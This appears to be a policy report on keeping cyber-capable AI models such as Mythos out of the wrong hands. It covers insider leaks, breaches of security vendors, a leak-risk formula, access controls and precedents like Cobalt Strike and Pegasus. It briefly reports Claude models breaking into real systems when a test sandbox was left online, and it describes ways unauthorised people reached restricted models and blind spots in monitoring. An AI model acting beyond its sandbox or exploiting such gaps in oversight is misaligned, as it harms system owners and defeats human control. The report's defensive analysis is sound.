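Peter Williams stole hacking tools for three years from his employer, Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds unknown flaws and sells exploits for them to the US government and its close allies. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that Williams approached Operation Zero, a Russian exploit broker, in April 2022 under the name John Taylor. He agreed to sell it a first exploit for about $240,000. By the summer of 2025 he had sold eight components under contracts that promised him more than $4 million, and had received at least $1.3 million.

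Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet. Williams used his authorized access to that network to copy the code to a portable drive. He then moved it to his own computer and removed anything that pointed to him or the company.

In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams became general manager the same month, and the company had him oversee the inquiry. It found no break-in, and Trenchant fired one of his subordinates. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while the subordinate took the blame, according to Zero Day. In June 2025 Williams signed another sale, for $500,000, although he knew the FBI was investigating.

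Williams confessed when FBI agents showed him their evidence, and pleaded guilty that October. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that in February 2026 the judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods. In May the court added $10 million in restitution, though prosecutors had wanted $35 million. By then Operation Zero had resold some of the tools to at least one other buyer, according to US officials.

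A vendor's engineer couldn't carry an API-wrapped model out on a portable drive, but could still use it to make exploits and sell them, possibly for a large profit. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built Windows exploits for about $2,000 each, while Williams's first sale was worth 120 times as much. This comparison overstates the likely profit because the Windows exploits used flaws that Microsoft had already patched, and brokers pay the most for flaws nobody else knows about, which Mythos also finds.

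An insider can also help criminals for much less money. In November 2025 CrowdStrike confirmed that it had dismissed an employee who had shared screenshots with outsiders. A criminal group, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, had posted them online. Its members said they had agreed to pay him $25,000 and had received login cookies, small files that keep a person signed in. CrowdStrike said nobody had broken into its systems and that it had passed the case to the police.

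Two other security professionals carried out attacks themselves. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response, which helps companies after a break-in, at the security company Sygnia. Kevin Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs for DigitalMint. In 2023 they and a third man used the BlackCat ransomware against several American companies and promised its makers 20% of any ransom. One victim paid about $1.2 million. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 to an extortion charge that carries up to 20 years in prison.

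Goldberg and Martin got their ransomware from a criminal group, not from their employers. Today a consultant with the same intentions might have access to a restricted cyber model at work and a good reason to discuss break-ins with it regularly. Background checks would probably have done little to prevent any of these cases. Williams had worked for Australia's electronic intelligence agency, and Trenchant was paying him well while he stole from the company.

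### Break-ins at security companies

An intruder who takes over an employee's account can do most of what that employee can. Security companies attract intruders because they hold information about many other organisations, and several have had break-ins since 2025.

In October 2025, F5, which makes equipment that directs and protects network traffic, disclosed that hackers working for a government had had long-term access to its systems. They had stolen source code and information about flaws F5 had not yet fixed. A scanner vendor's database would be an even better target, because it would hold findings about hundreds of companies' software.

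Two months earlier, thieves had stolen access tokens from Drift, a sales chat tool made by Salesloft, and used them to copy customer records from hundreds of companies. The victims included Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare, Zscaler and Tenable, which now sells a product built on Mythos. The thieves got records such as contact details and support requests, but not control of Tenable's products. Each security company had already given Drift a token that worked without a login, so the thieves didn't have to get past one.

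In March 2026, attackers tampered with Trivy, Aqua Security's free vulnerability scanner. The altered version stole passwords and keys from the systems where customers ran it. An intruder who altered a security product with a frontier model inside it in the same way could get into customers' systems as well as reach the model.

Labs have the same problem with outside software. In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through a third-party product within 12 hours, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. The data they reached included meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and workplace chat messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026).

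Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it had not exposed model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It said its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

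The intrusion shows how fast AI agents can find a way in, but the separation protecting Anthropic's most valuable systems apparently held. A vendor needs the same separation between its ordinary business software and the credentials that give access to the model. This separation is easy to break by accident. For example, an engineer who pastes a working API key into a chat message to help a colleague exposes it to anyone who breaks into the chat.

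### How the risk grows with the number of people

Suppose *n* people can reach a restricted model, and each has a chance *p* of leaking access in a given year by selling it, sharing it or losing it to a thief. If the leaks are independent, the formula used earlier for weights installed at many sites gives the chance of at least one leak:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here are the results for a few values:

| People with access | *p* = 0.01% a year | *p* = 0.1% a year | *p* = 1% a year |
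|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Any value for *p* is a guess. In the middle column, one person in a thousand leaks access each year. At that rate, a vendor could give access to at most 51 people and keep its yearly risk of a leak below 5%. A lab that supplied ten such vendors would still face a 40% chance each year of a leak from at least one of them.

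Shortening the list of people reduces the risk by a larger proportion when the list is already short. At the middle rate, going from 100 people to 50 roughly halves the risk, while going from 5,000 to 2,500 lowers it only from 99% to 92%.

Lindner made the same argument in words. He thought thousands of people across the Glasswing companies probably had access to Mythos Preview, and said of a leak that "it was bound to happen". With 5,000 people and a yearly rate of 0.1% per person, the formula supports him, since a leak is very likely within a year. But the chance of a leak on any given day is only about 1.4%, and the Discord group reportedly got in on the first day.

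One likely reason is that the risk is uneven over time, since people who hunt for new models try hardest on launch day. Another is that the contractor may not have been among Lindner's thousands. *n* should include everyone whose account works, even if the lab hasn't approved them for the model.

Leaks are often not independent. Suppose 1,000 employees use one login system, and their accounts can leak only through a break-in at that system, which has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. Each account has a 0.1% risk, and the chance of at least one leak in a year is also 0.1%, compared with 63% if the accounts leaked independently. But if the break-in happens, all 1,000 accounts leak together. The Drift theft was a shared failure of this kind. One leak can also lead to another, because an insider who has found a buyer may recruit a colleague.

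The formula also leaves out how long a leak lasts. Williams sold tools for three years, the Discord group had access for at least two weeks, and Anthropic shut Cathedral out within a day of its report. With 1,000 people and a yearly rate of 0.1%, there will be about one leak a year. If each lasts three years, about three will be open at any time, but if each lasts a day, somebody will have unauthorised access only about 0.3% of the time. A vendor that can't give fewer people access can still greatly reduce the danger by noticing leaks sooner.

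### Which controls would help?

A hardware key is a small device that an employee plugs in or taps to log in. It checks the website's address, so it won't work on a fake login page, and a stolen password is useless without it. It doesn't stop employees from misusing their own access. It also may not stop someone who copies the cookie after login, which is what the criminals in the CrowdStrike case said they had received. A harness sends its requests automatically, using an API key with no one present to tap a device, so the vendor has to protect the API key in some other way.

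Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before anyone changes the harness, opens a free-form session with the model or exports raw replies. It is one of the few controls that would hinder someone like Williams. How well it works depends on who chooses the second person. If each of 1,000 employees has a 0.1% chance of being dishonest in a given year, there is about a 63% chance that at least one is dishonest and a 26% chance that at least two are. If dishonest employees can find each other and approve each other's requests, the control therefore only cuts the yearly risk from the first figure to the second. If the system picks the approver at random, a dishonest employee has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a dishonest colleague.

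Honest approvers can be careless. Anthropic admitted in its August post that staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use longer. A tired engineer who approves 50 harness changes a day will probably make the same mistake. The approver also shouldn't report to the person making the request, since few employees would refuse their general manager.

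Logs that the lab can read are most useful against an insider who has power over the vendor's records. An investigator in Williams's position could steer an internal inquiry but could not alter traffic records that Anthropic keeps. The logs can identify a person only if each employee has their own credential. If 50 engineers share one API key, the lab can tell only that someone at the vendor sent the request.

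Filters that look for dangerous requests would have missed the Discord group, because a request for a simple website isn't dangerous. A check on who was using the model, and from where, might have caught them. Anthropic keeps ordinary records for only 30 days, so in a case as long as Williams's, most of the evidence would have been gone before anyone looked for it.

Insiders would be even harder to catch if a security vendor used Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to hold its own monitoring records, because the person reviewing the records might be the insider. Anthropic could reduce that risk by requiring vendors to send serious warnings to someone outside the product team, or to Anthropic itself.

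Keys tied to one task limit what an insider or thief can do with any access they get. In a code scanner, they could work like this:

1. A customer starts a scan, and the product records which repository it covers.
2. A separate key service checks that the scan is genuine and issues a key that works for one hour, with one model, one set of instructions and that repository.
3. A gateway outside the sandbox holds the key and attaches it to each request, so neither the model nor anyone who breaks into the sandbox can copy it.
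4. The key expires when the scan ends.

A thief who stole one of these keys could use the model only for someone else's scan, and only for an hour. Similarly, limiting each contractor's key to the models that contractor was testing would have stopped the Discord group. Task keys wouldn't stop the engineer with the fake customer account, because the key service would treat that scan as genuine. They also give great power to the few people who run the key service, so those people need the strictest approval rules.

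Anthropic already asks for part of this arrangement from organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It asks them to keep API keys outside the test environment, block internet access by default, and have a monitor that can stop a run. Anthropic wrote these rules after three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems because an outside evaluator's environment was left connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic says it has also reduced the number of people and programs within the company that have permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data. At the end of August it was still developing similar practices for partners that use Mythos 5.

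If these controls fail, the lab can cut off the whole organisation. Anthropic withdrew Mythos from a South Korean telecommunications company in 2026 after US officials raised concerns about it, according to press coverage republished by Rep. Liccardo's office. Cutting off a security vendor would stop a dishonest engineer at once, but it would also cut off honest users, as the June shutdown did. If the lab could disable one employee's key instead, it could act on much weaker evidence.

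## What happened when other dual-use security tools were sold only to vetted buyers?

Organisations hire red teams to attack their systems and report how far they got. To do this well, a red team needs software that behaves like a real intruder's, so the software is also useful to real intruders. Companies selling such software have vetted buyers for more than a decade, but criminals have still obtained it.

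| Tool | Released | First known misuse | How attackers got it | What limited the misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | 2012 | 2016 at the latest | Cracked copies, mostly of old versions | Server takedowns and better detection |
| Brute Ratel | December 2020 | July 2022 at the latest | Fake companies, a leaked licence, then a cracked copy | Revoking licences, until the crack |
| Shellter Elite 11.0 | 16 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | A paying customer's copy | A detection rule and an expiry date |

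### Cobalt Strike

Security testers use Cobalt Strike to imitate what an intruder does after breaking in. They plant a small program called a beacon on one computer, and it fetches commands from their server, such as to steal passwords or move to another machine. Cobalt Strike's makers vetted buyers and screened sales under US export rules, but each customer received a copy to run on their own computers. Criminals removed the licence check from some copies and shared them. By 2016, a gang that robbed banks was using the tool so heavily that researchers named the gang Cobalt.

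Both criminals and state-sponsored groups used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, usually older versions, according to SecurityWeek's *Cobalt Strike Abuse Dropped 80% in Two Years*. One cracked copy helped attackers take over more than 80% of the Irish health service's IT system in 2021. Microsoft estimates that hackers used such copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices over two years.

Vetting also shut out some defenders. Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) quotes a complaint that Cobalt Strike's previous owner had limited security vendors' ability to buy it. Vendors that wanted to test their products against Cobalt Strike could therefore have more trouble getting a copy than criminals, who got theirs illegally.

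The security company Fortra bought Cobalt Strike in 2020. In April 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group that shares threat information among health organisations, obtained a US court order that let them seize internet domains linked to criminal use of the tool (SANS, *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike*, 2023). They could not delete the cracked copies, but a beacon, the program Cobalt Strike runs on a victim's computer, can't receive commands if it can't reach its server.

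Police used the same approach in June 2024. In one week, an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency targeted 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and shut down 593 of them, or 86%.

Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. The partners had seized more than 200 domains. They had also cut the average time between detecting and taking down a server to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

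Faster takedowns reduce misuse even if nobody catches the criminals. If criminals set up ten servers a day, cutting each server's lifespan from 14 days to seven reduces the number running at any time from 140 to 70. But a week is still long enough for many attacks. The AI agents in the PaperCut campaign broke into a server less than four hours after starting work on their exploit.

The 80% figure is encouraging, but it comes from the company that sells the product, and it counts copies of one tool instead of attacks. Security products had also become good at spotting Cobalt Strike, which SANS gives as one reason some attackers switched to Brute Ratel. Some of the fall may therefore be due to criminals changing tools.

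### Brute Ratel

Chetan Nayak, who developed the attack-simulation tool Brute Ratel, advertised that it could evade endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. A one-year licence cost $2,500. Buyers had to use a business email address, and Nayak checked their work history, according to NetSec.News. He also reserved the right to cancel a licence and help the police if a buyer misused the tool.

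The Center for Internet Security's *Brute Ratel* reports that some attackers got around these checks by setting up fake American companies and applying for licences, while others bought licences from insiders at real customers. According to Nayak, who is the only source for this account, a customer's disgruntled employee leaked the licence used in attacks that Unit 42 described in 2022. The programs that Brute Ratel generated identified the licence holder, so he could trace the licence and revoke it.

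On 13 September 2022, someone uploaded a valid copy of Brute Ratel to VirusTotal, the malware-scanning site. Nayak said that a Russian-speaking group called Molecules then removed the activation check. Copies spread across several large criminal forums, and Nayak could not cut off the people using them by revoking a licence.

Nayak accused the security company MdSec of leaking that second copy and uploading it to VirusTotal. In *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground*, BushidoToken (2022) calls the accusation unfounded and disproven, and says nobody knows who uploaded the file.

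Sophos found that attacks with Brute Ratel remained rare and targeted after the crack, at least at first, although some probably went unnoticed because the tool is good at avoiding detection. Criminal sellers were charging $4,000 for a recent version, $1,000 more than Nayak did, while many leaked versions of Cobalt Strike were free. Some sellers rented out Brute Ratel as a service instead, for $2,250 a year plus a $500 set-up fee.

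### Shellter Elite

Shellter disguises other programs so that antivirus software and EDR miss them. Red teams use it to avoid rewriting their tools every time a security product starts detecting them. Its maker, the Shellter Project, limited sales by country and vetted the companies that bought its paid versions. The Shellter Project said this had prevented leaks since February 2023.

Elastic Security Labs' *Taking SHELLTER* traces how quickly version 11.0 of Shellter Elite reached criminals. Each program the tool disguises contains three dates, including when the attack began and when the user's licence expires. The Shellter Project released the version on 16 April 2025. The earliest sample in Elastic's list, which carried a password stealer called Lumma, dates from 27 April. By 16 May someone was selling the tool on a criminal forum. Attackers also used fake sponsorship offers to send YouTube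 creators malware disguised with the tool.

The licences in all five listed samples expired on 17 April 2026 at 19:17:24, matching to a fraction of a second. From this, Elastic inferred that the criminals probably had a single copy. If the licence ran for a year, the customer bought it the day after release, and the criminals had it within ten days.

The Shellter Project confirmed that the copy came from a company that had recently bought licences. It is less clear whether the company leaked it deliberately. SecurityWeek's *Legitimate Shellter Pen-Testing Tool Used in Malware Attacks* describes the copy as stolen from the customer. The Shellter Project later said it wanted to prevent both malicious and accidental sharing of unauthorised copies.

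The Shellter Project accused Elastic of knowing about the misuse for months and seeking publicity instead of warning Shellter. Elastic told The Hacker News (2025) that it first noticed suspicious activity on 18 June and published its findings within two weeks of identifying the tool. The misuse began in April, but that doesn't mean Elastic knew about it then.

The dispute showed that the Shellter Project had little visibility into misuse of its tool. It identified the customer only after Elastic supplied samples. It had been about to release a version that was better at avoiding detection, which the same customer would have received if unrelated reasons hadn't delayed it. The company then planned stronger copy protection.

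The licence's expiry date helped in two ways. Shellter's code checks it in 28 places, so programs made with the leaked copy should have stopped working properly in April 2026, unless someone removed the checks. Before then, the date could also be used to identify those programs, though it wasn't meant for that. Elastic wrote a detection rule that looks for that exact date, and any other security company could search for it too.

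### Metasploit and the case for publishing

Metasploit, by contrast, is open for anyone to download or contribute to. H. D. Moore released it in 2003 as a free collection of exploits and tools for running them, and the security company Rapid7 has managed it since 2009.

Supporters of publishing argue that skilled attackers already have exploits, while most defenders can't write their own. A free exploit lets a school's only IT employee check whether a server is vulnerable and prove to a sceptical manager that it needs a patch. Security vendors can also study a published tool freely, which was not always possible with Cobalt Strike.

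Critics reply that writing a reliable exploit is often the hardest part of an attack, and publishing one gives it to people who couldn't have written it. Attackers can use it immediately, but defenders may need weeks to install a patch on every machine.

Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a serious flaw in Windows, in May 2019. Metasploit published an exploit for it that September, and by early November attackers were using code based on that exploit to install cryptocurrency miners on victims' computers. Critics of Metasploit can point out that publishing the exploit saved the attackers some work. Supporters can answer that defenders had nearly four months to patch before the exploit came out, and that the attacks were crude compared with the self-spreading worm many people had feared.

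Vetting buyers of a commercial tool also achieves less when attackers can use free alternatives. The DFIR Report's *Nitrogen Campaign Drops Sliver and Ends With BlackCat Ransomware* (2024) describes an attack from November 2023 in which the intruders installed both Cobalt Strike and Sliver, a free tool with similar functions. They used other free programs to map the network and move through it. Losing Cobalt Strike might have slowed them down, but it probably wouldn't have stopped them.

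### Pegasus: a seller that kept control

Commercial spyware is the closest precedent for a hosted model. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can secretly take over a phone, copy its messages and turn on its microphone. NSO sells it only to governments, and Israel's defence ministry must license the exports.

WhatsApp sued NSO for using its messaging service to infect phones. WhatsApp's court filings, unsealed in 2024, describe an arrangement much like embedded deployment. A customer enters a phone number, and NSO's system delivers the exploit, installs the spyware and returns the data, so the customer doesn't need to write or even see an exploit.

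Selling only to vetted buyers did little to protect the people those buyers targeted. A government that wants to spy on a journalist with Pegasus only has to enter the journalist's phone number, because spying on phones is the tool's intended task.

NSO and WhatsApp disagree about how much NSO could see of its customers' use of Pegasus. NSO has long said that its customers operate Pegasus and that it doesn't know whom they target, though it can require them to hand over records if it investigates a complaint. WhatsApp argued that NSO controlled nearly the whole process. NSO could cut customers off, and the court documents show that it had disconnected ten of them for abuse.

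These powers have not ended the abuse. *Targeting Democracy* (2026), by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus that year against Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests. If NSO sold only to approved governments, one of them was probably responsible.

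The problem extends well beyond NSO. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools or services. In October 2026, Apple warned people in 99 countries that commercial spyware had targeted them (Starks, 2026, *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections*).

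Courts have had a limited effect. In October 2025 a US judge barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users but cut the damages from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The order blocks only one route into a phone, so NSO can still sell Pegasus to customers who use other routes.

Hosting didn't keep the exploits secret either, because each attack sends one to the victim's phone, where researchers may capture it. In August 2024 Google's threat researchers reported that hackers they linked to the Russian government had used exploits very similar to earlier ones from the spyware companies NSO and Intellexa. Google didn't know how the hackers had got them. Patches for the flaws were already available, so the exploits worked only on phones and computers without recent updates.

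### Export controls and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments have also tried to control who can buy these tools. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement dating from 1996, member countries keep a common list of weapons and dual-use goods that need an export licence. In 2013, the 41 members added tools connected with "intrusion software".

To count as intrusion software, software had to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to either take or change data, or make a program follow instructions from outside. The rules covered systems for creating, controlling or delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

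Security companies objected when the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the Wassenaar controls in 2015. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* explains that vendors such as Symantec and FireEye thought the definition covered their products, because endpoint security software also changes how other programs run. The control on development technology could have covered proofs of concept, which researchers routinely send one another. An American who found a flaw in a German company's software might have needed a licence before emailing the company the details.

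The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal after receiving many critical comments, and the United States asked the other members to change the wording. They did not agree to all the changes it wanted in 2016. In December 2017, they added exemptions for people who report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks across borders. CyberScoop reported that officials, companies and researchers broadly welcomed the exemptions. The United States adopted its own version of the rules in 2021.

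A proof of concept looks the same whoever sends it, so the exemptions had to depend on why someone was sharing it, which is harder to check than to write into a law. AI filters face the same difficulty.

It is hard to tell how much misuse the controls have prevented. In one year, EU countries received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance products, only 18 of them for intrusion software, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The low number could mean that companies export little of it, or that some don't apply for licences. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) argues that the EU has failed to stop surveillance exports to governments that violate human rights. Licensing does at least give officials a chance to assess each sale. Bromley and Brockmann (2026), in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, recommend publishing approvals and refusals so that others can follow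 the market.

Two gaps in export controls matter especially for hosted models. The first is that countries disagree about how export law applies to hosted services, whose customers don't download the program. WorldECR's *Cloud-based spyware poses export control challenge, experts warn* (2025) describes this as a growing problem for surveillance tools. The second is resale, because a licence gives a government little information about who uses a tool if the named buyer passes it on. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) found that brokers and resellers are essential to the market in hacking tools, but that current policies often miss them because their business is opaque.

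### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started a separate effort in 2024, the Pall Mall Process, to address commercial hacking tools and services, including spyware, exploits and hackers for hire. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice for governments, which at least 27 countries have supported.

On 11 November 2026, Britain and France set out guidelines for commercial hacking companies. The guidelines call on companies to vet customers, build in technical safeguards, monitor for abuse, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). Of the 43 countries represented at the conference, 14 endorsed the guidelines, including the United States, Germany and Japan.

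The guidelines are not binding, and there is no penalty for ignoring them. Martin expects any pressure on companies to come from governments that buy the tools or license their export. This could work, since losing government contracts would hurt a spyware company far more than a critical report would. But the same governments may want to use the tools themselves.

*Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) quotes Natalia Krapiva of the digital-rights group Access Now, who said civil society had pushed for stronger rules, with mandatory technical kill switches, more transparency and stricter checks on customers. She said the guidelines reflected "often contradicting views" among the people who negotiated them.

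*International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), published by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, found little evidence that any country had changed its behaviour after signing the earlier code. Spyware companies were still present, or had technical infrastructure, in seven of the signatory countries. The Record reported in 2025 that the companies taking part were not the ones causing concern. Fortra has joined, for example, but its problem is stolen copies of its software, which a promise to vet customers would not recover.

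### What carries over to a hosted model

A model that stays on the lab's servers avoids the worst problem with Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel, because customers never receive a copy they could crack. Only someone who obtained the weights could use the model outside the lab's control. The table compares the three arrangements.

| | Shipped attack tool | Hosted spyware | Hosted model inside a security product |
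|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer holds | The program | A way to choose targets and read their data | The artifact |
| What the seller can see | Very little after the sale | Disputed | Requests and replies |
| How the seller can stop misuse | Cancel the licence, unless someone has removed the check | Disconnect the customer | Close the account or withdraw the model |
| What can still escape | The whole tool | Exploits captured from victims | Patches, findings and any exploits built from them |
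| Who can still misuse it | Anyone with a copy | Approved customers | Approved customers, and anyone who steals their accounts |

Hosting also solves the problem of old versions, because a lab can retire an old model or add a safeguard for every customer at once. Fortra, by contrast, is still trying to track down copies of Cobalt Strike versions it stopped selling years ago, and better copy protection in a new release doesn't affect those copies.

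The methods that criminals used to get past Brute Ratel's checks would still work on AI security products, at least for a while. A fake company that passes vetting gets a working account, and a disgruntled employee can sell a login. Anthropic has already reported misuse of enterprise customers' stolen credentials. The lab can cut off this access by closing the account, whereas a cracked program can keep circulating for years. But an hour's access may be enough for someone who plans to scan stolen code only once.

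A vendor also has to notice misuse before it can cut off a customer. The Shellter Project learned from Elastic that its tool was being misused, and much of what the public knows about Pegasus comes from researchers who examined victims' phones. A lab is less likely to get this kind of help, because an exploit that an attacker builds from a scanner's patch has no licence date or other mark connecting it to the lab's model. The lab has to find the misuse in its own records, and it may have only 30 days.

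Approved customers of a code scanner are probably less dangerous than the Pegasus record suggests. Pegasus customers buy it to spy on people without their consent, while most companies buy a scanner to fix their own software. Pegasus customers are also governments, which are harder to investigate or refuse than ordinary businesses. Pegasus is a closer comparison for products such as Cisco's AI Defense, where the customer chooses a live system and the model attacks it.

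Spyware is easier to detect, though, than a scan of stolen source code. Pegasus can leave traces on a phone, and Apple or The Citizen Lab may find them and warn the owner, but a scan leaves the code's owner no traces to examine.

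## Why do labs also give some defenders direct access, and what does that undo?

Some defenders can't do their jobs with only a model's finished output. A hospital can install a finished patch, but someone taking apart new malware needs the model's first answer to know what to ask next. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore let vetted people prompt their cyber models directly, in addition to offering products that contain them. At Anthropic, an individual with a passport and a paid account can apply for this access.

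### What an artifact leaves out

AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes asking Claude Code to explain malware that searched computers for Claude Code's own files. Claude Code refused and pointed to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. A model embedded in a patching tool couldn't have helped either, because customers can't type questions into the tool.

Companies under attack have the same problem. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio recalls that Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models during the incident. Responders have to follow evidence that nobody predicted, so a product with one fixed task is a poor substitute for direct access to a model.

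Research into new attack methods also takes many rounds of questions. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, a security company, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber had taken less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't managed after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose this remark for its own announcement, so it may not be typical.

Customers who receive only a list of findings also can't use the model to test whether a flaw is exploitable, which matters because many findings are wrong. CrowdStrike's *Beyond the Model* (2026) describes early tests in which frontier models produced thousands of possible vulnerabilities, most of them theoretical, unreachable by an attacker or impossible to reproduce.

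CrowdStrike then built a harness with three kinds of checks:

1. Threat modelling directed the model to code that an attacker could reach.
2. Validation removed theoretical findings before analysts saw them.
3. Exploit verification tested whether someone could reproduce the flaws, and combine them, in a realistic environment.

About 20% of findings were false with the harness, compared with close to 80% with a generic approach. At the higher rate, an analyst has to discard 800 false alarms to find 200 real flaws. At the lower rate, the analyst would discard only 50 to find the same 200. CrowdStrike sells the harness and doesn't report how much each check contributed. The 20% is also provisional, because people had not yet fully reviewed all the findings.

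The harness, running Mythos Preview, reported more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 43 open-source products and rated 26% of them high or critical. About half of the confirmed findings came with a working proof of concept.

These results suggest that customers lose less on routine scans than they seem to, because a vendor can test the findings inside the product and return only those it confirms. But someone at the vendor needs direct access to the model to build those tests, and the tests can't cover every customer's circumstances. For example, a factory that runs a heavily modified controller may need to know whether a flaw still matters on its equipment, which it can't learn from a ranked list of findings.

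### Who gets direct access?

Project Glasswing started with about 50 organisations in April 2026 and had about 200 by June. The newcomers included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also joined, according to a Financial Times report cited by Techzine. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project.

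The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic based the count on a survey of a limited number of partners and thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Partners also shipped more fixes, and Anthropic says one Palo Alto Networks release had over five times the usual number of patches.

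On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its older Cyber Verification Program, which had let security teams use weaker models with fewer refusals. The merged programme has three tiers. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has had two tiers since August.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | People per organisation | Account security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Multi-factor login, with API keys replaced at least weekly |
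| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, background checks |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | Red Team requirements plus single sign-on and malware protection |
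| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, malware analysis, incident response | Organisations and individuals | No published limit | Identity checks, with hardware keys for individual accounts |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced vulnerability research, exploit testing | Organisations and individuals | No published limit | Same as Blue |

All three Anthropic tiers include Mythos 5.2. They differ in how much security work the classifiers let through, so someone with Defense Access can prompt Mythos but may not get it to build an exploit. Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data. Anthropic requires data retention by default, but organisations with an existing exemption can keep it for internal work.

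An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID, describes their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. From 15 December it will also require phishing-resistant login and ban long-lived API keys.

Red Team applicants need more evidence. A testing firm can show public credit for finding a flaw or a recognised accreditation. Anthropic aims to decide in two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. It reviews Specialized applications with the US government and sets no deadline.

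In OpenAI's example of what Red adds, GPT-5.6 Sol refused, even in Blue, a request for a tool that gets around the Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Red's GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request. Authorised testers may need such a tool, but password thieves use similar ones.

Neither Anthropic's programme guide nor OpenAI's August announcement gives the total number of people admitted, though OpenAI had already verified thousands of individuals through its programme.

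### The loosest route sets the limit

Through these programmes, the labs also provide their cyber models outside security products. A well-designed scanner protects only the access it provides, so an attacker who wants Mythos's skills can look for the least protected route to them.

The public Fable 5.2 is the easiest for an attacker to reach, but the attacker has to get past its classifiers. Defense Access relaxes those classifiers but requires an identity check. Red Team Access permits exploit development, which makes a testing firm's employees and logins more valuable targets. Leaving the prompt box out of the scanner doesn't stop an attacker who uses any of these three routes.

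Vetting has sometimes been quick. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes getting approval a few days after registering for the older programme, and he found its remaining restrictions more like suggestions than firm controls. That programme didn't include Mythos, and Anthropic has since added tiers and stricter account rules, so his experience is only weak evidence about the current programme.

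### Can direct access stay small?

The case for running both routes is that products can serve many customers while only a few people prompt the model. Suppose a vendor has 500 customers and 20 engineers with direct access. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 2%. If five people at each customer had direct access instead, 2,500 people could leak it and the chance would be about 92%. This assumes that leaks are independent, but the difference is large enough to be a good argument for products.

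The argument weakens as the direct-access programmes grow. Glasswing quadrupled in eight weeks, and its members are now moving to Specialized Access, which allows up to 25 people per organisation. If all of the roughly 200 organisations filled their places, about 5,000 people would have Anthropic's least restricted access to Mythos.

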